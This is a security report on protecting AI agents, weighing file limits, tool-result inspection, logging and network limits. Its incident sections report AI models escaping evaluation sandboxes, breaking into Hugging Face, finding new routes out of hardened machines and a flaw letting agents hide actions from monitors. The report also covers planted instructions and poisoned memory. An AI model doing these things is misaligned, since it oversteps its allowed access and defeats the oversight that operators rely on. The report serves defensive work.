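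Limiting which files an agent can read reduces what it can leak by any route. In Claude for Government, administrators can specify which folders users may attach. The agent itself must not be able to bypass these limits. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four open-source agents that run on a user's own machine and accept add-ons from strangers. In all four, the control over file access ran with the same privileges as the part that processed input, so an attacker who took over that part might also be able to bypass the file limits.

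The four included NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which runs an existing agent inside a secure sandbox. Like the others, it gave the model trusted and untrusted text in the same context. Pirch and colleagues consider some agent capabilities insecure by design, but think established methods from operating systems could reduce many of the weaknesses. They didn't study coding agents, which they say usually have tighter controls.

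Inspecting tool results can stop some planted instructions before the model reads them. In Claude Code and Cowork, tool calls pass through proxies that can check what a tool returns. Anthropic says a small, fast model can do this, though it adds delay and won't catch everything. The inspection has to happen live because logs may not reveal a leak afterwards.

Content inspection varies even among one company's products. Claude for Government has none built in. It can export records of tool calls, including the tool's name, the outcome and whether someone approved the call, to an agency's own log collector. From those records, a reviewer could see that the agent sent an email, but not whether the email contained a confidential file. To check that, the agency would need to inspect traffic at its own proxy.

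Logging and alerts help when other controls fail, if somebody acts on them. OpenAI's monitors weren't running on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke in. Even without that system, an internal team noticed forbidden internet access in late May. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several such warnings.

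After the attack, OpenAI set a rule that responders to its most severe alerts should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In the September incident, a person acknowledged the alert, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours. It was supposed to stop automatically and didn't, which left staff unsure whether to stop it, according to Business Standard. For most office or coding tasks, an automatic stop would cause little disruption, and an operator can test it in advance by triggering a false alert.

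| Exposure | Further control | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of passwords and keys | Keep credentials outside the sandbox | Misuse of an account through a connector |
| Leaks through a connector or web search | Remove the tool, narrow its account or require approval | Careless approvals and misuse of permitted actions |
| Leaks of private files by any route | Limit which folders the agent can read | Leaks of files the task needs |
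| Damaged or deleted files | Use read-only access, copies or backups | Errors that nobody notices |
| Planted instructions in tool results | Inspect results before the model reads them | Attacks that the inspection misses |
| Harmful code that someone merges | Review the code and restrict the tests' network access | Flaws that the reviewer misses |
| Poisoned memory | Check or clear saved text before each session | Instructions that look like ordinary notes |
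| A missing or defeated network limit | Test the boundary, log activity and stop the agent on an alert | Harm done before the stop |

Approval and inspection can miss things, so if an operator can do without a tool, removing it is safer than monitoring how the agent uses it.

### Should operators put more effort into network limits?

One reading of the 2026 record is that network limits are the layer most worth strengthening. Anthropic's incidents support this best, because a working block on internet access would have kept the models away from all three organisations, regardless of how the models interpreted the exercise. OpenAI's September incident also supports it, since the proxy stopped the direct request and the leak came through a neighbouring route that the company could close.

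OpenAI's response fits this reading. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* puts network and access protections first in its plan for securing research systems, followed by confined execution and regular automated testing. The company resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October after barring internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments with several layers of isolation. OpenAI evidently thinks these measures are worth the effort, but that doesn't prove the new limits will hold.

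The opposing reading is that network limits give false assurance against capable agents, and it rests mainly on OpenAI's two incidents. OpenAI had validated its sandbox before July, and Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the upgrades the company made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient. In September, OpenAI still assumed in its safety case that the model couldn't reach the live internet. The company later had its own agents attack the strengthened defences, and the agents found new paths to the internet and ways out of hardened virtual machines.

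In October, the outside reviewers METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, also reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, so the same agent might get past both a limit and the monitoring meant to catch it. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times.

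Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told a conference in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening and could easily spread to financial markets, Hindustan Times reports. His example was the Hugging Face attack, so he was interpreting that incident, not adding evidence about how often limits fail.

The Hugging Face attack also took place under unusual conditions. The models' task was to exploit software, they ran with reduced safeguards, and the agents mainly responsible used a very large amount of reasoning. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents kept trying increasingly risky approaches instead of giving up. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding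 software could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure in these tests more than a hundredfold.

An agent that is formatting a spreadsheet is therefore much less likely to attack its sandbox. But OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to have similar abilities soon. A planted instruction could also lead an ordinary agent to look for a way out of its sandbox.

The argument for strengthening network limits seems stronger than the argument that they give false assurance, because even the failures reveal particular gaps that operators can close. Still, the risk of false assurance is a good reason not to put more in the sandbox just because its allowlist is short. Before putting customer records there, the operator needs to know what would still protect them once the agent reached the internet.
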